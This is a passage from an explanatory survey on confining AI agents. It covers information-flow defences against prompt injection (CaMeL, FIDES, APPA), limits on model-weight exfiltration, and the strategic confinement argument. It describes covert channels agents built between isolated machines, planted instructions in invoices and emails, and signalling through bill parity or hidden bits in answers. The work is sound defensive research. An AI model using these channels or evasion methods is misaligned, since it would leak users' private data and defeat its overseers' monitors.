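OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes tests in which agents were asked to communicate between isolated virtual machines on shared hardware and did so, although most of the tests supplied the channel or a protocol. An agent may therefore be able to do some of the encoding and sending that, in Millen's account, a spy needs a Trojan horse to do. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) reports that in one test the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the channel and the code.

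As the same article points out, the tests do not show that agents would communicate this way without being asked. The tests also favoured the attacker, because the agents had source code for the infrastructure and documents describing possible weaknesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, which also reports that most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is some reassurance about that system, but it does not prove that the system has no flaws.

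### Why nobody can certify the agent

Lampson's one general remedy for bad performance is to certify the program. This classically means writing down what the program should do and then checking that the code does it, but both steps fail for an agent.

Nobody can write a complete specification of the agent's task, because dealing sensibly with whatever arrives in a mailbox has no exact rules like those for adding up payslips. A partial specification is possible, such as "never reveal the salary to anyone but the tax office", but the agent could still reveal the salary by implication in a message that never mentions it.

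The code is not much help either, because a language model's ordinary code only describes how to multiply and add very large sets of numbers. The agent's behaviour depends on the values that training gave those numbers, and the code contains no rule for when to forward a message. Denning and Denning's compiler could trace flows through the calculations, but in a typical model every word of output depends on all the text before it. The compiler would therefore have to give every output the combined labels of everything the agent had read. That would be safe, but no more precise than labelling the whole process.

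*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* discusses some possible ways around this. An agent can write an ordinary program and submit it for certification, but that certifies only part of what the agent does. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is sending a hidden message, but this works only if they can interpret what they find, and a model can learn to obscure those signs.

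The paper also argues that agents trained to cooperate often have several equally good ways to do so, and chance events in training determine which one they settle on. For example, two agents might list deductions by size or alphabetically. An outsider who sees only the list cannot tell whether the order is an arbitrary habit or a signal, and cannot rerun the training to see which habit it produces.

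Testing is still useful because it can show that an agent often follows planted instructions, but it cannot prove that the agent never will, since nobody can try every possible message. A new version of the model may behave differently, so testers have to repeat the tests for each version.

The remaining option is to certify the software around the agent, such as the kernel, the mail service and whatever checks each action. Lampson observed that confinement is a constraint that a system imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. OpenAI's policy, quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, reflects the same view by requiring its boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". The agent then stays outside the trusted computing base, as the tax program did. But the boundary cannot make the agent do its job properly, and if the job includes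 writing to the accountant, the boundary has to let the message through.

### Yampolskiy's AI confinement problem

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied Lampson's problem to AI before such agents existed. *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) defines the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI system to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever confines it authorises the exchange.

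The paper responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested in 2010 that people should first develop very capable AI inside a simulated world. Chalmers recognised that a perfectly sealed simulation would be pointless, because nobody could observe what happened in it. Yampolskiy therefore looked for safe ways to communicate with the confined system. One was to ask it only questions that people could answer without it, given more time and money. Another was to limit the form of its answers. An answer chosen from four options conveys at most two bits, much as Lampson's restricted bill conveyed only a few bits.

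Lampson wanted to keep a customer's data from the service's owner, whereas Yampolskiy wanted to protect the outside world from the system itself, which might use even a permitted answer to influence the people who read it. Withholding information from the system can therefore matter as much as preventing leaks, because knowledge of its operators could help the system persuade them.

In a reply to commentators the same year, Chalmers welcomed the connection with Lampson but doubted that people should keep every AI system confined forever, even one they had reason to think benign. He argued that somebody would probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. His argument concerns the purpose of confinement. If the purpose is to gain time to study a system, slow and limited answers may be acceptable. But the borrower wants a finished tax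 return, and an agent that could only answer multiple-choice questions would leave most of the work undone.

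## Does information-flow control keep AI agents within their task?

Information-flow control can stop many attacks in which a stranger's text manipulates an AI agent, even if the language model follows instructions in that text. The system labels data by source and checks the labels before each action, so nobody has to certify the model. In tests, agents with these checks resisted nearly every attack but often completed fewer ordinary tasks. The labels do not distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one, and the best-known designs assume that the model planning the work can be trusted.

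### Labels on an invoice

Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent, "Pay the invoice that the plumber emailed me this week." The agent can read the shopkeeper's mailbox, look up saved payees, make payments and send email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels that would fit this case. Every value has a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted.

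| Value | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's request | anyone | trusted |
| The plumber's account number in the saved payees | the shopkeeper | trusted |
| The amount and account number on the emailed invoice | the shopkeeper and the plumber | untrusted |
| Each of the other emails | its sender and recipients | untrusted |

The labels combine as in Denning's lattice, so only people allowed to read every input can read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

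Two rules use these labels. Under the trusted-action rule, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and the details both come from trusted data. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent may send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

Suppose the plumber's email contains a planted instruction to send the whole mailbox to a stranger, and the model follows it. The permitted-flow rule blocks the message because the stranger is not a permitted reader of the shopkeeper's other mail.

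Suppose instead that the invoice gives the stranger's account number. Paying it reveals no secret, so the permitted-flow rule does not stop the payment. The trusted-action rule blocks it because the account number came from an email.

The same rule would also block the account number on a genuine invoice, which arrives by the same route. The agent can still pay the plumber if it takes the number from the saved payees, much as the company in the Clark–Wilson example relied on its supplier register. The amount, however, appears only in the email. A policy can set different trust requirements for different details of an action. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a message's recipient must be trusted but its text need not be. A bank could similarly accept an untrusted amount below some limit, as long as the payee is trusted.

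### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 suggestion to divide an agent's work between two language models so that the one making the decisions never reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which would handle the invoice as follows.

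1. The planner, a language model, receives the shopkeeper's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program:

```
email   := find_email(from = "plumber")
amount  := quarantined_model("What is the total?", email)
account := saved_payee("plumber")
pay(account, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the planner cannot read.
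3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools. Planted text can make it return the wrong amount, but cannot make it send mail.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they are labels on data and do not grant access to anything.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, the policies are Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments and then allow or deny it.

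The planted request to forward the mailbox now fails before any rule applies, because the program never sends mail. Payments still need the policy check. If the planner's program had taken the account number from the email, the stranger could have received the payment without changing any step of the plan.

Most published tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59.

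Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested CaMeL on the benchmark's sixteen banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the policy checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without the checks and 18 with them. Across both models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks, and none of 588 succeeded with them.

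These teams compared CaMeL with their own systems and had to adapt or configure it themselves, so their results may understate its performance. But the banking runs indicate what each part contributes. Garby and colleagues classed 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack as needing a tool call that would never appear in the plan. The division between the two models generally defeats those attacks without any labels, so the checks matter mainly for the other 47.

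CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent with no defence. The planner can be expensive because it has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the planner accounted for most of the cost because its plans had to cover every situation that might come up.

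### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the planner decide one step at a time. The planner would read the plumber's email with an ordinary tool call, but FIDES hides any part of the result that would make the planner's labels more restrictive and puts a variable name in its place. The planner can read the trusted parts, and can pass the hidden parts to other tools or to a quarantined model without reading them.

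The planner may also open a variable. If it opens the plumber's email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, and the trusted-action rule will block any payment. CaMeL's planner can write a program with branches that depend on an email, but it cannot read the email and then plan new steps.

As an intermediate option, FIDES can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. The label records the answer's type, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" where it would reject untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their experiments.

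The tests of FIDES used GPT-4o on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 36 attack goals, and the results are averaged over five runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

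The middle row shows the effect of label creep. After an ordinary agent reads one untrusted message, its whole conversation is treated as untrusted, and it can take few consequential actions. FIDES recovers part of the loss by hiding untrusted data, except in the travel tasks. Many tools in those tasks accept untrusted decisions, so hiding the data helped little, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables lowered the result. With o1, a stronger model, the travel result rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

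After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without checks, 21 on FIDES without checks and none on either system with checks. The result somewhat overstates the protection, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and someone labelling a real mailbox does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which add time and expense that its designers had not yet tried to reduce.

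### Asking the user

When a rule blocks a payment, the agent can ask the shopkeeper. Accepting the account number in the email is an endorsement, which raises the number's integrity from untrusted to trusted. Letting the agent send a private email to an accountant is a declassification. Military systems left such decisions to officers or trusted programs, but an agent's user may have to make them several times a day.

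Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the main benefit of flow control is fewer requests for approval. They consider comparisons such as the one in the table unfair, because in real use a person would have to approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a rule.

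The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner the rules, so that it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving individual actions. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement of the email replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with earlier designs, and it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without asking the user.

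Endorsing an email is riskier than approving a payment, because the endorsement also covers any planted instructions the user failed to notice. Kolluri and colleagues did not allow an equivalent endorsement for releasing private information. Whether the agent may release it depends on the situation, so they thought people should approve each release separately.

The experiments counted how often the agent would have to ask, assuming the user would say yes. They did not test whether users would recognise a bad request. A shopkeeper who sees "Pay $240 to account 5512?" probably doesn't know the plumber's account number by heart, and can only compare it with the email the agent took it from. The approval adds protection if the shopkeeper checks the number against an old receipt or phones the plumber. Costa and colleagues also warn that people tire of answering many such prompts.

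### Continuing after a blocked step

In the system that Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe in *APPA*, each new piece of data can only lower the agent's trust level or shorten the list of permitted readers. They prove that an agent that has opened the plumber's email cannot undo the effect on its labels by reading more, so they designed APPA to tell the agent which steps, if any, could lead out of a block.

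One solution is to have a separate branch of the agent read the email. Before the branch starts, the main agent sets the form of the branch's answer, for example a whole number of cents up to 50,000. The branch becomes untrusted when it reads the email. APPA checks that the answer has the right form, passes it on and discards the rest of the branch's conversation, so the planted text never reaches the main agent. A manipulated branch could still return the wrong amount, so whoever sets up the system has to decide whether to treat the number as trusted.

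A blocked call can also proceed through a ruling, in which a person, a fixed rule or a second model approves that exact call. For example, a ruling that approves a payment of 240 dollars to a particular account lets the agent make that payment once, without changing any labels. A block may also clear when the agent completes a step that the policy requires first, such as getting a manager's approval, or when a trusted program cleans the data.

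Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two sets of workplace tasks. None of the 1,320 runs ended in a successful attack. Depending on the model and the instructions, APPA completed 64 to 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentThreatBench, a published set of 24, and 87 to 91 per cent of those in Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer scenarios. With one model, the Bench-Corp completion rate fell from 88 per cent to 56.5 per cent without separate branches and to 35 per cent without the advice on how to get past a block, so the agent completed many of the tasks only because it could recover.

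On Bench-Corp, two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent of the tasks and let 26 to 35 per cent of attacks succeed. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both versions, and these left out several restrictions that the scenarios test, so the results are a poor measure of how well FIDES could do. They did not use AgentDojo because, they report, the latest models resist its attacks without any defence. If so, a perfect score on AgentDojo with a recent model is weak evidence that a defence works.

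### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues wanted a proof that would cover every agent that could be written in a given language, including agents that generate and run their own programs. Their language, LLMbda, has operations for sending text to a model, starting a separate conversation, clearing a conversation and checking labels. The interpreter labels every value and the conversation itself.

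The paper's main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for the randomness of a model's answers. If two mailboxes differ only in their private letters and the agent always finishes, an observer who sees only public results must be equally likely to see any given result with either mailbox. If the agent sometimes fails to finish, for instance because a check stops it, the probabilities may differ a little.

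Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the agent fails to finish with the first and second mailbox. Let Δ be half the sum, over all public results, of the differences in probability. Then

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If the agent fails to finish 2 per cent of the time with one mailbox and 4 per cent with the other, Δ is at most 0.03. The bound is weaker when the checks stop the agent more often, because whether they stop it can depend on the private letters.

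A second theorem shows that endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, cannot weaken the guarantee about secrets. A program that endorses the plumber's account number may still pay the wrong person. The proofs are machine-checked and apply to the interpreter that runs the agents. They assume that the data is labelled correctly and that the tools contain the right checks. They also treat every data source as part of the program, although a real mailbox is outside it.

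Garby and colleagues built an agent in this language, called Randori, which tests its program with simulated tools until it works and only then runs it on the real accounts. Randori may endorse particular values, but it must choose them before it reads any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

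### Forged invoices and repeated payments

Both successful attacks were versions of the forged invoice. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, and the forged file had the same labels as a genuine one. When Randori could not endorse anything, the rules blocked the attack, but they also blocked the same task when the file was genuine. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which CaMeL's designers considered outside their threat model.

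Labels show where a value came from, not whether it is true. To detect the forgery, the agent needs to compare the invoice with other information, such as an order, a record of the plumber's visit or the saved account number. Clark and Wilson's payment procedure made such comparisons, and a payment tool could too.

In some kinds of work, agents often have to follow instructions they find along the way. Costa and colleagues classified 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks as depending on data the agent has yet to read, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were of this type, and it failed them because its rules worked as intended.

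Restricting untrusted data to a yes-or-no answer helps only if a wrong answer would do little harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a confidential draft has approval for release. That one-bit answer decides whether the draft leaves the organisation. For the invoice, the equivalent question is whether the plumber has finished the work. The agent should ask the shopkeeper, who has the authority to decide, rather than a model reading the plumber's email.

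Zhou and Zhang treat flow control as one of four kinds of protection that agents need, along with written policies, limits on delegated authority and checks on individual actions. An agent could pay a genuine invoice twice if the bank's reply got lost and the agent tried again. Both payments would go to a trusted account for the right amount, so the two flow rules would allow both. Preventing the second payment requires a record of earlier payments. *CaMeLoT* makes a related criticism, calling CaMeL's policies "temporally local". APPA keeps a log of completed actions, but the log would not include the first payment if the bank's reply never arrived.

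Delegation can also break the protection, because one agent may pass on untrusted text that the next accepts as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when each agent is protected by CaMeL. In their tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none when the agents sent each other instructions and data separately.

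### If the planner is untrusted

CaMeL and FIDES are designed to protect agents from manipulation by outsiders. Kolluri and colleagues explain that both assume the user, the tools and the planner's model are trustworthy, and that only the data may be hostile.

If the planner is untrusted, the trusted-action rule gives much less protection. The planner could write an account number of its own choosing into the program, and the interpreter would treat the number as trusted because no email had contributed to it.

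The permitted-flow rule can still protect the mailbox, but only if the system always enforces it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a policy in which a tool that sends data has to satisfy just one of the two rules, so that a user can ask the agent to send a private file to somebody new. An untrusted planner could use this exception to send the mailbox to anyone. Costa and colleagues note that a system can require both rules. The shopkeeper would then need to declassify a file before the agent could send it to a new accountant.

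Even with both rules in force, a planner could leak information through implicit flows, for example by choosing which of two public web pages to look up based on the shopkeeper's bank balance. FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies into a message but not its choice of actions. They thought a stricter rule would be impractical, because after reading anything secret the agent could no longer use any tool whose effects outsiders might see. An honest planner would rarely leak much this way, but an untrusted one could do it repeatedly.

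CaMeL's interpreter tracks branches that depend on secrets, but Garby and colleagues found flows that it misses, including the kind in Fenton's example from the 1970s. LLMbda closes those gaps. If a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised planner can do only what the checks in the trusted tools allow. Endorsements let the planner get untrusted data past the integrity checks, but the guarantee about secrets still holds.

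APPA treats the model as untrusted, and the model cannot forge a ruling or widen the limits within which a person or program may grant one. Neither APPA nor FIDES covers covert channels such as timing. APPA does give some protection against information hidden in the wording of messages, because once the agent has read the shopkeeper's private mail, everything it writes has that mail's labels and cannot go to the plumber without a ruling. But if the shopkeeper sees nothing wrong with a message and approves it, any information hidden in its wording goes out too.

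## Does limiting how much can leak limit the harm?

Limiting how much can leak protects very large secrets, such as the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produces. It does much less for a password and almost nothing for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a particular illness. The same number of leaked bits can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the receiver learns from them.

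Nobody can close every channel out of a useful agent. Lampson's fallback was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, and the Orange Book's guidelines followed the same approach.

### One bit per second

The table compares a channel that carries one bit per second with the one that Maurice and colleagues built between two cloud machines, which carried about 362,000 bits per second.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 362,000 bits per second |
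|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 second | less than a millisecond |
| A cryptographic key | 512 | 8 minutes 32 seconds | 1.4 milliseconds |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | about 250,000 years | about 8 months |

A channel limited to one bit per second is far too slow for stealing the weights, but it can leak the key in a few minutes. The Orange Book suggested ignoring channels slower than about 0.1 bits per second, yet even at that rate the key would leak in under an hour and a half.

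### Limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic used this difference in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with more than a hundred security measures. These were mainly meant to defend against sophisticated attackers other than states, and they included limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. Copying the weights would cause unusually heavy traffic, which security systems could then block. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected eventually to make them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected.

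A company that offers a model to the public cannot limit its total traffic very strictly. To make a terabyte take a year to leave, it would have to send out less than about 2.7 gigabytes a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such companies often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. The paper describes a thief who controls a server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customers.

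Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence against model theft that repeats requests on a trusted server, using the same random numbers, and compares the answers. Even answers that nobody has tampered with do not always match, because processors round numbers slightly differently, so a thief can still hide some data in the differences. They estimate that the check would let a thief use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

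A slow theft also gives the company more time to notice. If the company has a fixed probability p of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ.

If a thief needs 200 days to copy a model's weights and has a 1 per cent chance of being detected each day, the theft succeeds about 13 per cent of the time, according to a formula in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that compression could make the stolen file 16 to 100 times smaller, although its main tests used small open models. With a file 16 times smaller, the theft would take 12.5 days and succeed about 88 per cent of the time. A company that relies on the size of its weights to slow theft therefore has to plan for a much smaller file than the one it stores.

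Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, improved the check by adding up weak evidence over many answers. If normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set up the monitor, the monitor has at most a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. In tests on four models, it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word) over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking the 512-bit key would take only about 17,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting leaks to such low rates might slow the theft of weights enough but would not protect small secrets.

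### Two programs that leak about 64 bits

Counting bits can also mislead when two secrets are the same size. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret inputs. Researchers in this field commonly measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy,

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)),

which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to state the value of X. The leak is then the attacker's uncertainty before seeing the output minus the average uncertainty afterwards. This difference is called mutual information.

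*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows what is wrong with this measure using two programs, given here for a random 512-bit key:

```
A   if key mod 8 = 0 then output key else output 1
B   output the last 65 bits of key
```

Program A reveals a 512-bit key completely if the key is divisible by 8, as one key in eight is. Otherwise it reveals only that the key is not divisible by 8. The mutual information between the key and A's output is about 64.2 bits, because A leaks 512 bits an eighth of the time and very little the rest. Program B always leaks 65 bits of the key. By this measure B is slightly worse, but an attacker who sees its output still has to guess the other 447 bits.

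Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the program runs, this chance, V(X), is the probability of the likeliest value. After the attacker sees the output Y, it is on average

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · maxₓ p(x|y).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of V(X|Y) divided by V(X), so each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's chance.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
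| Mutual information | 64.2 bits | 65 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁴⁴⁷ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 509 bits | 65 bits |

Smith acknowledged that no single number could describe every threat. Asking whether a secret equals a certain value leaks one bit by the new measure, and so does asking whether it is at most that value. But fourteen well-chosen questions of the second type are always enough to find a four-digit code, whereas fourteen wrong guesses leave 9,986 possibilities.

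### What the attacker gains

An attacker may not need the whole secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) therefore assigns a value to each pair of a guess and a true secret, representing how much the attacker gains from that guess. The value can be high for guessing only part of the secret or some property of it.

A later paper by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, discusses a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000. Each password has 10 random bits.

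| What the attacker wants | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 passwords | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰ |
| Any one user's password | 1 in 1,024 | certain |

The program leaks 10 bits in both cases, because the attacker's chance of guessing the secret rises by a factor of 2¹⁰. The leak is no use to an attacker who needs every password, but it provides all that is needed by one who wants access to a single account.

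The earlier paper also proved a result that shows how far a capacity limit can help. If gains range from 0 to 1 and a program has N possible outputs, seeing the output can multiply the attacker's best expected gain by at most N. This is because each output leads the attacker to one guess, and making that guess only when the output appears cannot gain more than making it every time. A total leak of C bits allows 2ᶜ different outputs, so

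expected gain after the leak ≤ 2ᶜ × expected gain before it.

A capacity limit limits harm, but the limit is proportional to what the attacker could already achieve without the leak. One leaked bit can raise the chance of guessing a 512-bit key from 1 in 2⁵¹² to 1 in 2⁵¹¹, which makes no practical difference. If the secret is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, one bit can raise the chance of guessing it from 50% to 100%.

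### The strategic confinement argument

In June 2026, Christian Schroeder de Witt applied this problem to AI agents that can choose what to leak. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* starts from Lampson's customer, service and owner, and its argument has four premises.

1. The customer cannot close the channel between the service and the owner, only limit its capacity. The total leak is at most the capacity of each message times the number of messages.
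2. The service and the owner can both reason about what the data mean and how the other will interpret a signal.
3. They know enough in common to expect the same fact to be the important one. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. Two people who have to meet in a city without having agreed on a place may both go to the main railway station.
4. The data include a fact that takes very few bits to state but would do great harm if it got out.

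The agents therefore do not have to use the channel to agree on a question. They can use all its capacity for the answer, which may be a single bit, so a low limit on leakage does not imply a low limit on harm.

Suppose the borrower's tax agent finds a letter about a serious illness, and the owner of the service also sells life insurance. The agent can make the bill an odd or an even number of cents. If the owner's agent expects a message about the borrower's health and knows which kind of bill means "ill", a single bill can reveal the illness.

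Schroeder de Witt argues that a capacity limit supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not single out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

The last of these conditions needs to be stricter. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit. If a channel carries a single bit but reverses it 11 per cent of the time, its capacity is half a bit, so it meets the condition. But a receiver can still be right about the fact 89 per cent of the time by believing the message. The customer would have to reduce the capacity to about a hundredth of a bit to bring that down to 56 per cent. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives the stronger requirement that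 the channel carry almost no information about the fact.

### How strong is the argument?

The note reports no experiments of its own. Its weakest premise is probably that the agents will choose the same fact and the same code without agreeing on them beforehand. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models often made matching choices in coordination games, but also preliminary work suggesting that success depends on shared documents, repeated contact and common knowledge. OpenAI's tests of communication between isolated machines do not settle the question, because the testers had asked the agents to communicate.

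The argument also assumes that someone is looking for the signal. If the service's owner is honest, nobody learns anything from an odd number of cents on the bill. But a stranger who plants instructions in the agent's mail can specify the signal there, so they don't need a Schelling point. They only need to see some output that the agent controls.

Schroeder de Witt contrasts agents with conventional programs, which have no reason to leak a credit score rather than some arbitrary part of the record. This contrast underestimates the Trojan horse, because a programmer could have written the 1973 tax program to leak only whether the borrower was in debt. The result on expected gains already covers such a program, since it holds for every way of turning a secret into an output and for every gain function. Schroeder de Witt accepts that researchers in quantitative information flow already knew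 that leakage and harm could diverge, and presents the note as a reinterpretation of confinement.

Agents add to the older problem because they can decide which fact to look for after reading the data, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance. An agent might recognise that a letter from a clinic matters more than anything in the payslips, even if nobody expected the mailbox to contain one. Schroeder de Witt points out that the abilities this requires, such as planning and understanding what others will infer, are among those that make agents useful, so developers are unlikely to leave them out.

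According to the note, ordinary capacity limits still work where the harm is spread over many bits of the data. This large exception covers the model weights that Anthropic protects with traffic limits.

### A terabyte and a diagnosis

Suppose an agent has access to a terabyte of model weights and can leak one bit per second. In a year it can send slightly less than four megabytes, or about four millionths of the total. Choosing the most valuable part to leak would not help much if part of a model is worth far less than the whole, as Brown and colleagues assume. Even if compression made the file 100 times smaller, the theft would take about 2,500 years. The limit therefore protects the weights even if the agent is strategic, unless a short secret gives access to them. For example, if a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the agent needs to leak only the key.

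The borrower's diagnosis is different because one bit is enough to leak it. Reducing the rate to one bit per day would delay the leak by a day at most. That delay could be enough to protect a secret that soon expires, such as a company's plan to announce a takeover tomorrow, but an insurer would still be interested in the diagnosis next week.

To protect the diagnosis, the borrower must ensure that nothing the owner sees depends on it. If the price is agreed beforehand, the agent cannot signal through the amount of the bill, though it might signal through the wording or timing of a message. The borrower could also keep the letter from the agent and have a trusted program supply only the total of any deductible medical costs. The agent then cannot leak the name of the illness, but a large total would still suggest that somebody is ill.
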